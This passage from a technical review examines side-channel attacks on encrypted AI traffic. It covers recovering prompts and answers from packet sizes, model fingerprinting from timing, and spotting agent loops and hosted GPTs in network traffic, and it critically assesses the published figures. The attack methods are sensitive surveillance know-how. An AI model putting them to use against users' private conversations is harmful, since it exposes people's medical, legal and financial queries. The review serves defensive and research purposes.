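GPT-4o mini leaked less through Microsoft's service than through OpenAI's, so the leak depends on how a company delivers the text as well as on the model. Sending several tokens at a time reduced the leak for some providers but wasn't a reliable defence. Alibaba's Qwen models sent more than four per message, and the attack still scored 99% on them. For most of the models, packet sizes revealed far more than timing. On Mistral Large, the attack scored 100% using sizes alone and 64% using timing alone. For the Gemini models, which bundled their tokens heavily, timing was slightly more revealing than size.

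The columns on the right are the ones that matter for surveillance, and they look alarming. For 17 models, an observer could supposedly find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations among 10,000 times as many innocent ones without a single false alarm. But McDonald and Bar Or never ran a test at that ratio. They extrapolated from their ordinary test data, and the calculation is

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-positive rate)

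The result depends on a false-positive rate too small to measure well. The 10.5% figure for GPT-4.1 mini corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,340 background conversations. That number is a fifth of the Quora questions, so it is probably the size of the test set. If so, an entry of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 attempts. A single false alarm would have lowered the projected precision at 20% recall to about 4.5%. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as one in 780, and at that rate more than 98 of every 100 alarms would be false.

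McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but they also argue that a real observer could do better than they did by collecting more data or by waiting until the same person had set off several alarms. The point about data has some support. They recorded 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, and every classifier kept improving as its training set grew. However, the background questions covered topics such as rainbows, plant cells and coding bootcamps. An observer in a real network would also encounter questions about tax evasion or bank compliance, and the answers to those might look much more like the target.

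The experiment shows that answers about one narrow subject share a recognisable pattern of sizes, even when the question is reworded, and that this held for most commercial services in 2025. We can't tell from it how many innocent people an internet provider would flag.

### Recovering both sides of a conversation

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the user's prompt as well as the answer. They assume the attacker knows which model the victim is using and has access to the same application, as a colleague in the same office might.

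The attacker first asks the application thousands of questions as an ordinary customer and stores each conversation with its traffic. When the victim's traffic arrives, a classifier identifies the likely topic, and a retrieval program finds the stored conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model on the attacker's own machine then writes an answer in the style of those examples, restricted to tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets. Another model generates prompts that could have led to that answer. The attacker sends these prompts to the application, checks which one produces traffic closest to the victim's, and adds the results to the collection. The attacker repeats this loop three times.

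Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,200 conversations in six set-ups. Half were requests for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and half concerned clauses in contracts. They report an average success rate of 95%, counting an attempt as successful if the recovered prompt and answer were at least 50% similar to the originals. The queries cost about $55, and the attack took around 150 hours on graphics processors.

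The medical prompts inflate that figure. Zhang and colleagues generated them from structured patient data, so they all looked alike. Before the attack reconstructed anything, the stored examples already scored 0.943 for similarity of meaning with the victims' prompts. The final guesses scored between 0.937 and 0.962. In the legal data, where the prompts varied more, the score rose modestly, from 0.470 to between 0.54 and 0.58.

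The attack did well on the answers. The table shows how often the classifier chose the right topic from ten legal topics, and how closely the recovered answers matched the originals letter by letter, with 1 meaning identical. The stored examples scored 0.416 for letter-by-letter match. vLLM is open-source software for running models.

| Application | Tokens per packet | Right topic | Similarity of recovered answer |
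|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | One | 92.9% | 0.896 |
| A chatbot that a developer built on GPT-4o | One | 89.2% | 0.857 |
| A chatbot on a vLLM server that pads its output | One | 89.6% | 0.940 |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three | 88.7% | 0.707 |
| An API from a vLLM server | Several | 85.6% | 0.719 |
| GPT-4o's API | Usually two | 80.7% | 0.493 |

The attack recovered most of the letters in all three chatbots' answers. The APIs revealed only the combined length of several tokens, and against GPT-4o's API the attack barely improved on the stored examples. The scores cover at most the first 300 tokens of an answer, and they got worse as the text got longer because each wrong word makes the model's next guess more likely to be wrong.

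The padded server in the table still revealed token lengths because the padding protects only the connection between the model and the developer's website. The website's server removes the padding and streams the answer to the visitor one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most sites built on another company's model are exposed in this way. They judged that only the chat websites OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves are properly protected, but they didn't attack those sites.

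A larger test used 100 legal topics of very unequal popularity. The classifier still identified the right topic in 92% of cases for a chatbot and 80% for an API. But this was a closed-world test, in which every conversation was about a contract clause and the attacker knew the list of topics.

### Guessing ahead

Grouping tokens can itself create a leak if the size of the group depends on the text. Many services speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a faster method, often a smaller model, guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one step and outputs several tokens together if they are right, but only one if the first guess is wrong. Predictable phrases therefore come out in groups and surprising words one at a time, so packet sizes reveal which parts of the text were predictable. Hiding the length of each token doesn't prevent this, because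 the number of tokens in each packet still varies.

Wei and colleagues tried to identify prompts from this pattern. They took 50 questions about diseases and medicines, recorded the packet sizes of up to 30 answers to each, and trained a classifier to identify which question had prompted a new answer. In the most realistic test, the model (Llama 3 8B, with a form of speculative decoding called EAGLE) ran on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client. The classifier identified the right question 77.6% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

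That result required a low temperature of 0.3. Temperature is the setting for how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. At 1.0 the answers varied more and accuracy fell to 24%. Temperature had almost no effect on accuracy with REST, a different technique that looks up its guesses in a store of earlier conversations. The classifier scored 99.6% there even at 1.0.

The attacker also had to know the 50 questions word for word. When Wei and colleagues trained on the original questions and tested on paraphrases, accuracy was at most 19% to 40%, depending on the technique. They also trained on a list of common diseases, without knowledge of the real questions, and counted a guess as correct if the disease had similar symptoms. Accuracy was then 23% to 36%, compared with 6% for choosing at random from the same list. These lower figures are the relevant ones for an eavesdropper who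 doesn't know what to expect.

### Timing alone

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, 2024) used the delays between packets and ignored their sizes. Speculative decoding and similar shortcuts save more time on easy text than on hard text, so the speed of an answer depends partly on its content. According to McDonald and Bar Or, the attack could distinguish between kinds of prompt, and an active attacker could sometimes recover sensitive information. The attack worked on commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude.

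Delays are an unreliable signal because a busy server or a congested link also changes them. When Wei and colleagues tested the timing method on their own remote server, it identified the right question 14.4% of the time, compared with 77.6% for packet sizes. Under a simulated heavy load, the timing method's accuracy fell to 6.4%. They assumed that load wouldn't affect packet sizes at all, and they were promoting a rival method, but McDonald and Bar Or also found that packet sizes worked better than timing for most of their 28 models.

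### When the service doesn't stream

A service can avoid all these leaks by sending the answer in one piece, but an observer can still see the answer's size and how long it took. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) shows that the two together can be revealing.

A model spends roughly the same time on each token, so the total time shows how many it wrote. If a model takes half a second to start and then 0.02 seconds per token, an answer that takes 4.5 seconds contains about 200 tokens. If the encrypted answer holds 800 bytes of text, it averages about four bytes per token. This ratio differs between languages because the programs that split text into tokens were trained on far more text in some languages than in others. Chinese and Korean text, for example, has fewer bytes per token than English.

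Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used the ratio, together with the length of the answer relative to the request, to work out which language somebody was translating into. They were right 83% of the time against Tower, a translation model on a server in Amazon's cloud, but they had 50 requests to study, all into the same language. In a version of the test that gave them exact token counts, they were right only 48% of the time from a single request, though there were ten languages to choose from.

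Their other experiment concerned programs that sort text into two classes and explain the decision. Models tend to write longer explanations for one class than for the other. Over the internet, the total response time was enough to identify the class GPT-4o had chosen in 75% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. The leak is stronger if the examples in the developer's prompt also have longer explanations for the class that the model tends to explain at greater length. With examples of equal length, exact token counts were enough to identify the class chosen by a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, in 63% to 67% of cases.

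The attacker has to know what task the program performs. The experimenters also assumed a server that handled one request at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many customers at once. To compensate, they sent test requests every minute to measure the current speed, but an internet provider searching last month's records couldn't do that.

### How far the results are out of date

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and several of the services have changed since. Cloudflare began adding random padding in March 2024. McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about their attack in June 2025, and by that November OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced countermeasures. Other providers declined to act or never replied. All the attack results in *Whisper Leak* predate these fixes, so the scores for those four companies do not apply to their current services.

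It is less clear whether APIs pad their responses. McDonald and Bar Or say that OpenAI now pads its streamed responses, citing an update to the library developers use to call its API. Zhang, Wu and colleagues wrote at about the same time that, as far as they knew, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad an API. Anyone with an account can check a service by comparing packet sizes with the text they receive, which is how the researchers started.

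### What an agent's tokens would add

None of these experiments recorded an agent's traffic. Their most useful result for recognising agents is that a stream of tokens is a sign that a model is writing. The SesameOp backdoor, for example, picked up stored messages, which doesn't produce such a stream, so the lack of one could have shown that no model was answering.

Even this use goes a little beyond the evidence. The classifiers were trained and tested only on traffic from language models, so nobody measured how often a live transcript, a feed of share prices or a remote terminal session would look like that traffic. Weiss and colleagues avoided the problem by first selecting traffic from the service's known addresses. An observer who already has the address can use the stream to confirm that a model is producing the text, but these experiments didn't test whether the stream can identify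 a model without the address.

Sometimes the tokens also reveal the subject, but knowing the subject doesn't tell an observer whether a person or an agent asked. An answer about money laundering produces the same packets whether it appears in a chat window or goes to an agent drafting a compliance report.

Reconstructing an agent's text would differ from reconstructing a chat, because much of what a model writes for an agent is commands, code and the names of tools and files. The attack by Weiss and colleagues relied heavily on the polite openings of chatbot answers, but an attacker could train on agents' output instead. The fixed format of tool calls might make them easier to recognise than prose, though longer stretches of code would probably be harder to recover.

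The leak also exposes only what the model writes, while much of an agent's traffic is text it sends to the model, such as web pages, files and the output of commands. The agent sends that text all at once, so an observer learns little more than its total size. An agent also doesn't have to stream the replies. If it runs unattended, it can wait for the complete answer, which leaves the observer with the size and response time that Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used.

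## Can an observer tell which model is answering?

In laboratory tests, an observer can tell which model is answering if they have a short list of candidates and have already recorded traffic from each. The network address doesn't identify the model if a company serves several models from it, or if the address isn't listed anywhere.

### Why models differ on the wire

A model answers in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In the second, decoding, it produces the other tokens one at a time. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defence against timing leaks in model servers, splits the user's waiting time in the same way:

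total time = time to first token + sum of the gaps between later tokens

The time to first token depends mostly on the queue at the server and the length of the prompt, so it is a weak clue to which model is answering. The gaps between tokens are a better clue, because a larger model generally needs more computation for each token.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "fingerprinting" as a single token while another splits it into "finger" and "printing", so the same sentence can produce two different series of packet sizes. Their typical responses differ too. The same question may get two sentences from one model, a long list with headings from another, and a refusal from a third.

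The server's software then decides how many tokens to put in each message. With speculative decoding, that number varies from message to message, and Wei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between it and packet size. An observer can't easily separate the effects of this packing from those of the model itself.

### Inter-token timing

The gap between two successive tokens is the inter-token time. If the model produces token i at time tᵢ, then

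Δtᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) proposed using these gaps as a fingerprint. The method was meant for a customer who suspects that a new AI service is secretly forwarding prompts to an established company's model, but an eavesdropper could take the same measurements.

They ran 16 open models on one graphics card. The models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They measured the gaps on the same machine, then from another machine on the local network, and finally from Sweden with the server in Qatar. The table gives the average gap in milliseconds for five of the models, with the standard deviation in brackets.

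| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.2 (5.7) | 57 (101) |
| Phi 3, 3.8 billion | 4.2 (0.8) | 5.0 (9.4) | 84 (134) |
| Phi 3.5, 3.8 billion | 4.4 (1.1) | 4.8 (6.5) | 88 (138) |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 7.3 (0.7) | 7.7 (7.4) | 122 (187) |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 9.9 (0.7) | 10.3 (6.9) | 176 (306) |

On the same machine, each model kept a steady pace and the larger ones were generally slower. Over the internet, the average gaps were 13 to 21 times as long, and the variation within one model was greater than the differences between models.

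Alhazbi and colleagues attribute this to network conditions, but distance alone can't explain it. Suppose every packet takes a fixed time l to arrive, plus a small random delay εᵢ. The observer then measures

(tᵢ₊₁ + l + εᵢ₊₁) − (tᵢ + l + εᵢ) = Δtᵢ + (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

A fixed delay doesn't change the gaps between packets, and random delays average out to nearly zero over a long answer. The average gap grew so much that either the connection slowed the whole answer down or each packet carried more tokens. The second seems more likely, because the traffic passed through a tunnelling service that could have bundled tokens together. If so, bundling obscured the timing of the tokens more than distance did.

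A neural network trained on the raw internet recordings memorised them and failed on new data. It did much better when trained on 36 statistics calculated over half-second windows, including the burst rate and the irregularity of the gaps. It then identified most of the 16 models with F1 scores above 0.85, though the scores for the Phi models were only 0.6 to 0.7. Some of the statistics include packet sizes, so these results don't come from timing alone.

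The researchers then tried ten commercial models on the chat websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They trained the classifier on about 50 minutes of traffic from each model. It reached an F1 score of 85% on traffic from a different day and 74% when they trained it in Qatar and tested it in Sweden. It scored 71% when the traffic went through a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted tunnel, to a server in Germany. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced. OpenAI and Mistral have also added countermeasures to their streams.

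Most of the classifier's mistakes were between models from the same company, which makes its scores less useful than they look. An observer who can see OpenAI's address can already rule out Anthropic, and needs the classifier only to tell OpenAI's models apart.

### Ten models on one server

Pouryousef and colleagues ran a much larger test. They sent 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, using a separate session each time, which produced 60,000 exchanges. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on prompts that were not in its training data. It identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

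To find out which features mattered, they repeated the test with one session for each combination of model and prompt. With all 168 usable features, the classifier was 95.7% accurate. They then trained it on each group of features alone, and again on all the features outside that group.

| Group | Number of features | Accuracy with this group alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
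| Packet sizes | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rates | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Burst features alone did almost as well as the full set, and they were the only group whose removal reduced performance. This is partly because they make up nearly half of all the features, but a burst also combines size and timing, so it captures much of what the other groups measure separately. Classification from timing alone was correct only two times in three. An internet provider that keeps only the totals for each flow would probably get results close to those in the last two rows.

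The researchers also measured the leak in bits, which doesn't depend on the choice of classifier. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one model out of eight takes three such questions, and picking one out of ten takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 on average in the mathematical sense. The information that traffic X provides about model M is the uncertainty beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains:

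I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X)

The byte counts of the response bursts provided an estimated 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten equally likely models. The remaining 0.30 bits is equivalent to choosing between about 1.2 models (2 to the power of 0.30). A random forest using only these byte counts identified the right model 86.9% of the time. The gaps between packets provided 1.68 bits, which leaves the equivalent of about three candidates. These figures apply only to a list of ten. An observer with 1,000 candidates would need almost ten bits, and we can't tell from this experiment how many of those the bursts would provide.

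The size of the smallest burst in a response was almost enough to identify the model. It hardly changed between responses from the same model, and it took eight different values across the ten models. Generated text isn't that regular, so the cause is probably something fixed in the server's output. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest metadata or the messages that end a stream. Another possibility, which they didn't test, is the length of the model's name. OpenAI's streaming format, which many open-source servers copy, repeats the name in every message, so a longer name makes every message longer. If that is the cause, an operator could change part of the fingerprint by renaming the model.

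One of the ten models was Qwen3-14B, and another was the same model with further training in scientific reasoning. The classifier still recognised 100% of the traces from the base model and 96.7% of those from the further-trained one. Pouryousef and colleagues take this as a sign that further training alters the fingerprint by altering the answers. They may well be right, but the two models' names also differ in length, which could have helped the classifier tell them apart.

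### More candidates, new prompts and other temperatures

Accuracy fell slowly as the number of candidate models grew, from 98.5% with five to 92.2% with 20. The accuracy of a simpler classifier with 35 features fell from 76.0% to 48.8%. Hugging Face hosts far more than 20 language models, so an observer who can't narrow the list by other means would face a much harder problem than the one in the experiment.

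Rewriting the prompts reduced accuracy more. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt, a technique from *LLMmap* by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. (The starting point is lower than 97.7% because this test divided the data differently.) A model's name and other fixed labels stay the same when the prompt changes, so the fall suggests that much of the fingerprint comes from the answers. Agent software normally surrounds the user's task with long instructions, so an observer who had trained a classifier on plain questions could expect a similar loss of accuracy with agents.

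Changing the temperature reduced accuracy to 75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. The classifier was trained on traffic with the original prompts and settings. An observer could retrain it on traffic recorded under the changed conditions, which would presumably recover some of the lost accuracy.

### The kind of prompt

The same recordings allowed a second test, in which the observer knows the model and tries to work out what kind of request the user made. There were six categories: summarisation, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanations and adversarial requests (attempts to make the model misbehave). Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Pouryousef and colleagues give an accuracy of 76.7% in their abstract, but their detailed results are lower:

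| Traffic the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Requests and responses | 65.1% |
| Responses only | 67.4% |
| Requests only | 51.7% |

The requests were informative for a trivial reason. A summarisation prompt includes the text to summarise, so the typical one took up 1,388 bytes, compared with less than 300 in every other category. A user can easily make a prompt longer without changing the task, so the researchers prefer the result for responses only. Using only responses gave slightly higher accuracy than using all the traffic, but the difference means little because accuracy varied much more from model to model.

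Code was the hardest category to recognise. The classifier identified only 53% of the code requests and most often mistook the rest for mathematics, which produces similar step-by-step answers. The experiment used just ten prompts in each category, which is too small a sample to show how well the classifier would distinguish the categories across the variety of real requests.

### A fingerprint of the model or of the server?

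Canale and Soulis cite the 97.7% figure among results which establish that agent behaviour is "in principle, learnable from the network". But the figure comes from single questions to small open models (3 to 15 billion parameters) on the researchers' own server. It can't be assumed to hold for a commercial service, where a much larger model may run on many machines shared by thousands of customers.

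Because all ten models ran on one server, differences in hardware couldn't explain the results. But this setup left out the experiment that would matter most here, which is to train on a model at one provider and test on the same model at another. Alhazbi and colleagues didn't do this either, though they did compare hardware. On an ordinary processor, the average gaps ranged from about 20 to 140 milliseconds, so the fastest model on the processor was slower than the slowest on the graphics card. Speed alone would therefore have been a better guide to the hardware than to the model.

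Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied open-weight models on commercial services in late 2025. Of the 29 providers listed, 23 offered the DeepSeek-V3/R1 models. The delay before the first token and the speed afterwards also varied between these real providers when they served the same model, and several models responded faster in the last week of measurements than in the first. For one DeepSeek model, choosing providers by speed gave an average throughput about 90% higher than that of DeepSeek's own service. Several of the researchers work for the company whose routing service supplied the data, so they have an interest in finding such differences.

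Speed also changes with the number of other customers. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attack that uses the gaps between tokens to estimate how full a server's memory is, which would be impossible if the gaps depended only on the model. The text may also contain information about the server. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for an attacker who already knows the model to infer the server's software and hardware from the wording of its answers.

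Pouryousef and colleagues accept that their fingerprint reflects the whole serving system, not just the model. Alhazbi and colleagues respond to the problem of hardware changes by arguing that operators seldom change their machines and that an observer can recalibrate when they do. Recalibrating works for a customer who can send test prompts to the service, but an outsider often can't send them.

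### A model behind an unfamiliar address

Suppose an internet provider notices what looks like a streamed answer from an address that isn't on any list, and a classifier trained on 20 models labels it Qwen3-14B. The label is weak evidence, because the classifier has to pick one of its 20 models even if the stream comes from something else. A different label would also be weak evidence that the model isn't Qwen3-14B, because Qwen3-14B on unfamiliar hardware may not resemble the provider's recordings of it.

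An observer has a better chance of identifying the model if the unfamiliar server only forwards a well-known company's stream, because much of that company's fingerprint could survive. The closest evidence is the VPN test by Alhazbi and colleagues, but a VPN carries the original packets inside its own, whereas a forwarding server may repack the text.

If the server accepts requests from the public, the observer can question the model directly. Pasquini and colleagues needed as few as eight chosen queries to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies which of 94 models is answering 92.5% of the time, using 40 one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". These methods use the text of the answers, so padding and network delays don't affect them. But they don't work if the server requires a key the observer can't get, and they can't be applied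 to previously recorded traffic.

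## How does an agent's loop show in its traffic?

An agent sends a new request to the model after every tool call. Many agents include the whole history of the task each time, though some have stopped doing so. When an agent resends the history, someone watching the connection sees a series of growing uploads, each followed by a pause and a streamed reply. This pattern appears on the user's connection only if the agent runs on the user's machine.

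### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. Suppose the user asks it to fix a bug. Codex sends the model a request containing its standing instructions, a description of every available tool, some facts about the computer and the user's message, so the request is large even if the message is only ten words long. When the model calls a tool, such as a command that prints a file, Codex runs it, appends the model's reply and the tool's output to the previous request, and sends the whole thing again.

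An observer on the local network would see roughly this:

1. A large burst goes from the laptop to the model's address. A request of 48 kB fills about 33 packets.
2. The connection goes quiet while the request waits at the server and the model processes it.
3. The reply arrives as a long run of small packets.
4. The tool runs. If it reads a file or tests some code, the network stays silent. If it fetches a web page, the observer sees a DNS lookup and a connection to another site.
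5. A second large burst goes to the model, bigger than the first.

The agent sends its next request as soon as the tool finishes, so the gap in step 4 lasts about as long as the tool takes. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites recordings of agent sessions in which the median gap between requests was close to zero, compared with two to five seconds in workloads that represent people. A 40-second gap can come from a test suite that runs for 40 seconds or from a user who takes that long to approve a command.

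Fixing one bug takes dozens of these requests, according to Yu and Nathan's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (2026). But the number of requests isn't a reliable sign of an agent. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) traced runs of Claude Code and found that the number depends heavily on the task and the model.

### A worked example

Suppose the first request is 48 kB and each step adds 10 kB to the history: 2 kB for the model's reply and 8 kB for the tool's output. The size of request k, in kB, is then

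Uₖ = 48 + 10(k − 1)

and the first n requests add up to

Tₙ = 48n + 5n(n − 1)

Ten requests upload a total of 930 kB, 20 upload 2,860 kB and 40 upload 9,720 kB. Each doubling of the number of requests more than triples the upload, because the agent resends the earlier material with each one. Bolin acknowledges that the total grows quadratically, but says that running the model generally costs far more than the network traffic.

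An observer could estimate how much of the growth came from the tool. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) analyses measurements made for 3GPP, the mobile network standards body. In chat tests, each token took up about five bytes in a request and 398 to 440 bytes in a streamed reply, including the labels around it. A 400-token reply would therefore take about 170 kB to download but add only about 2 kB to the next request. If the observer sees a 170 kB reply and the next upload is 10 kB larger than the last, the tool probably returned about 8 kB. This estimate is rough because other services wrap their text differently, and Codex's history also includes encrypted blocks of the model's reasoning, which add to the upload.

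Real growth can be slower than in the example. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) describes coding runs that began with tens of thousands of tokens and grew by only hundreds with each tool result. At five bytes per token, the first request would be 100 kB or more, and each tool result would add a few kilobytes at most. An observer could still measure that growth from a full packet recording, but not from the totals for each connection alone.

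### What breaks the pattern

The simplest way to stop the uploads from growing is to keep the history on the server. The agent then sends only the new material and an identifier for the previous response. OpenAI's API already had this option in January 2026, but Codex didn't use it. Bolin says OpenAI wanted each request to be self-contained, partly to support customers who don't allow the company to retain their data.

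In April, Yu and Nathan presented a new mode in which the agent keeps a single connection open for the whole task. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex has since moved most of its traffic to this mode. OpenAI's developer guide, *WebSocket mode*, explains that the agent continues each turn by sending only new items. An observer who had learned to recognise Codex from Bolin's account would therefore have had to start again within a few months. The same connection can also carry several conversations at once, which makes it harder to match an upload to its reply.

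(Keeping the history on the server is different from prompt caching, in which the server reuses its earlier computation on text it has already processed. Bouazizi points out that caching can save computation while the client still sends all the text.)

An agent can also compress its requests before encrypting them. Compression shrinks the first request and the growth from one request to the next, but the uploads still get larger. They may grow less evenly, because a repetitive log compresses well and an encrypted block hardly compresses.

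The third change is context trimming. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so when the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The uploads grow, shrink suddenly and then start growing again.

The table applies each change to the worked example, with sizes in kB. It assumes that compression reduces everything to a quarter of its size and that trimming after the tenth request cuts the next one to 58 kB. It leaves out the extra request that produces the shorter history.

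| Request | Full history resent | History kept on the server | Compressed | Trimmed after request 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 | 58 | 8 | 14.5 | 58 |
| 10 | 138 | 8 | 34.5 | 138 |
| 11 | 148 | 8 | 37 | 58 |
| 20 | 238 | 8 | 59.5 | 148 |
| Total for 20 requests | 2,860 | 200 | 715 | 1,960 |

The growth disappears entirely only when the server stores the history. Even then, uploads alternate with streamed replies, so the loop remains visible, though less clearly.

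*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes agent runs that branch and carry out sub-tasks in parallel. Two sub-tasks with separate histories would produce two interleaved series of uploads, so upload sizes might rise and fall in no obvious order. An agent may therefore be running a loop even if its uploads don't grow steadily. Steady growth is still reasonable evidence of a loop, though a script that keeps adding to a document could also produce it.

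### Measurements of a working agent

In the draft 3GPP report that Bouazizi analysed, a personal assistant agent, running locally with a hosted model, carried out 200 tasks under ten sets of network conditions. On average, it uploaded 176 kB per task and downloaded 354 kB. These measurements don't support the report's initial finding that agent traffic is upload-heavy, although one might expect that pattern from an agent that keeps resending its history.

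The upload is close to the 174 kB total of the first three requests in the worked example. The download combines the model's replies with whatever the tools fetched, so the averages don't show which was larger. The labels around streamed text could account for much of the download, since about 850 tokens would fill 354 kB at the rates measured for chat. An observer looking for machines that upload more than they download would miss this agent, so the order and size of individual bursts would be a better guide.

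Bouazizi also reports the traffic between the agent and the program that gave it tasks. The average task was 144 bytes and the result about 20 kB. Network protocol overhead raised this to 3.8 kB in one direction and 50 kB in the other. The exchange stayed inside one machine in this experiment, but a similar one would cross the user's connection if the agent ran elsewhere.

### Where the agent runs

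An agent running on the user's machine sends its model calls and most of its tool traffic from that machine. If a company hosts the agent, the user's machine only sends the task and receives the result, and everything in between happens on the company's servers or leaves from them. An observer on the user's network then misses all the steps in between, while one watching traffic leave the servers misses only the steps that stay inside them.

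| Observer | Agent on the user's machine | Agent on a company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Local network or internet provider | Sees the loop and any tool traffic that uses the network; misses tools that work on local files | Sees the task, progress updates and result; misses the model calls and tool calls |
| Security software on the user's computer | Can see which program opens each connection and what commands it runs | Sees only the browser or app |
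| Website that the agent visits | Sees the user's address; misses the model calls | Sees the hosting company's address; misses the user's |
| Observer next to the hosting company's servers | Sees nothing, unless the company also runs the model | Sees many customers' tool traffic mixed together; misses model calls that stay inside the company's network |
| Model company | Can read the prompts, replies and tool results sent to the model; misses the tools' own connections | The same, or everything if it also hosts the agent |

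Canale and Soulis say that security software on the user's computer can't monitor agents that run entirely in the cloud, or agents inside virtual machines and containers, which are isolated environments on that computer. But a container's traffic still has to cross the local network, so a loop that the security software misses can show in the traffic at the router.

Codex CLI runs on the user's machine but, like Claude Code, can leave web searches to the model company's servers. Bolin explains that the same core software runs both Codex CLI and Codex Cloud, the hosted version. A user can therefore give the same job to much the same agent through either one, but only Codex CLI exposes the loop to the user's internet provider.

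### AgentPrint

The user's connection can still reveal something about a hosted agent, because the agent's progress affects when data arrives and how much. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested this in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), using an attack called AgentPrint to try to identify 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, reference files and tools. OpenAI's servers make all the tool calls, so the observer has to infer them from the traffic between ChatGPT and the user's browser.

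The researchers' examples show why that might work. One GPT streamed a description of a diagram's layout, and then the connection was nearly idle while an outside service drew the diagram. An image generator also sent text first and then paused, but a large burst of traffic followed when the picture was ready. A conversation without tools produced fairly even traffic.

A GPT reveals little when asked something unrelated to its purpose. One designed to write emails will answer a health question much as ordinary ChatGPT would. The researchers therefore wrote prompts to trigger each GPT's special functions, in two stages. They first asked the GPT to describe its functions, imagine situations in which someone would need them, and write the prompts that person might send. A GPT called Diagram listed six kinds of diagram it could draw, and the researchers had it write example prompts for each.

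They then refined the prompts using the GPTs' public descriptions and their own trial conversations. They learned, for instance, that a research assistant GPT needed a PDF file and that a tattoo designer GPT called for a theme, style, placement, size and colour. This gave them 150 prompts for each GPT. To avoid making the test too easy, they varied the prompts' lengths at random and gave the same prompts to GPTs with similar functions.

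An automated browser sent the prompts while another program recorded the traffic. The researchers discarded text-only answers of fewer than 500 characters and kept 7,311 recordings of the 50 GPTs. They divided each recording into W = 1,800 equal slices of time, so a 90-second conversation would have slices of 0.05 seconds. For each slice j and direction d, they calculated

N_d(j) = number of packets
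B_d(j) = total bytes

Taking two measures in each of two directions for each of 1,800 slices gives 7,200 numbers per conversation. A neural network adapted from website fingerprinting learned to recognise each GPT from these numbers.

The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the GPTs. The open-world test added GPTs that the attacker wasn't monitoring. The classifier received either the traffic to ChatGPT alone or all the browser's traffic, including connections to other sites.

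| Traffic | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All the browser's traffic | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The researchers report a main score of 0.866 and attribute most of its advantage over 0.824 to links that some GPTs gave to other websites. Their automated browser followed such a link half the time, so the size of the advantage depends on a guess about how often people would do the same. The 0.824 score is still far better than chance with 50 candidates, and it came from prompts that weren't in the classifier's training data.

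The small drop in the open world is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a real network, because the test included only 428 recordings of 166 unmonitored GPTs, about one recording in 18. There were 755,297 GPTs in October 2024. A few were much more popular than the rest, but an internet provider would also encounter ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The test also relied on the observer knowing when a conversation began and on the user doing nothing else online.

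A second classifier tried to recognise whether the GPT was calling an outside service, analysing a file, generating an image, sending the user to another site, or only writing text. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.924 in their main text but 0.889 in the appendix, for what appears to be the same test. They left out web browsing because it so often occurred with the other activities.

Many of these GPTs are also simpler than the agents described earlier in this section. Wherever possible, the researchers chose prompts that needed only one exchange with the user, and a GPT may make a single tool call before it answers. AgentPrint is good evidence that hosted tools leave traces in the user's traffic, but it doesn't show that an observer could recognise a coding agent that works for an hour on a company's servers and then sends back a short report.

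### From agents to occupations

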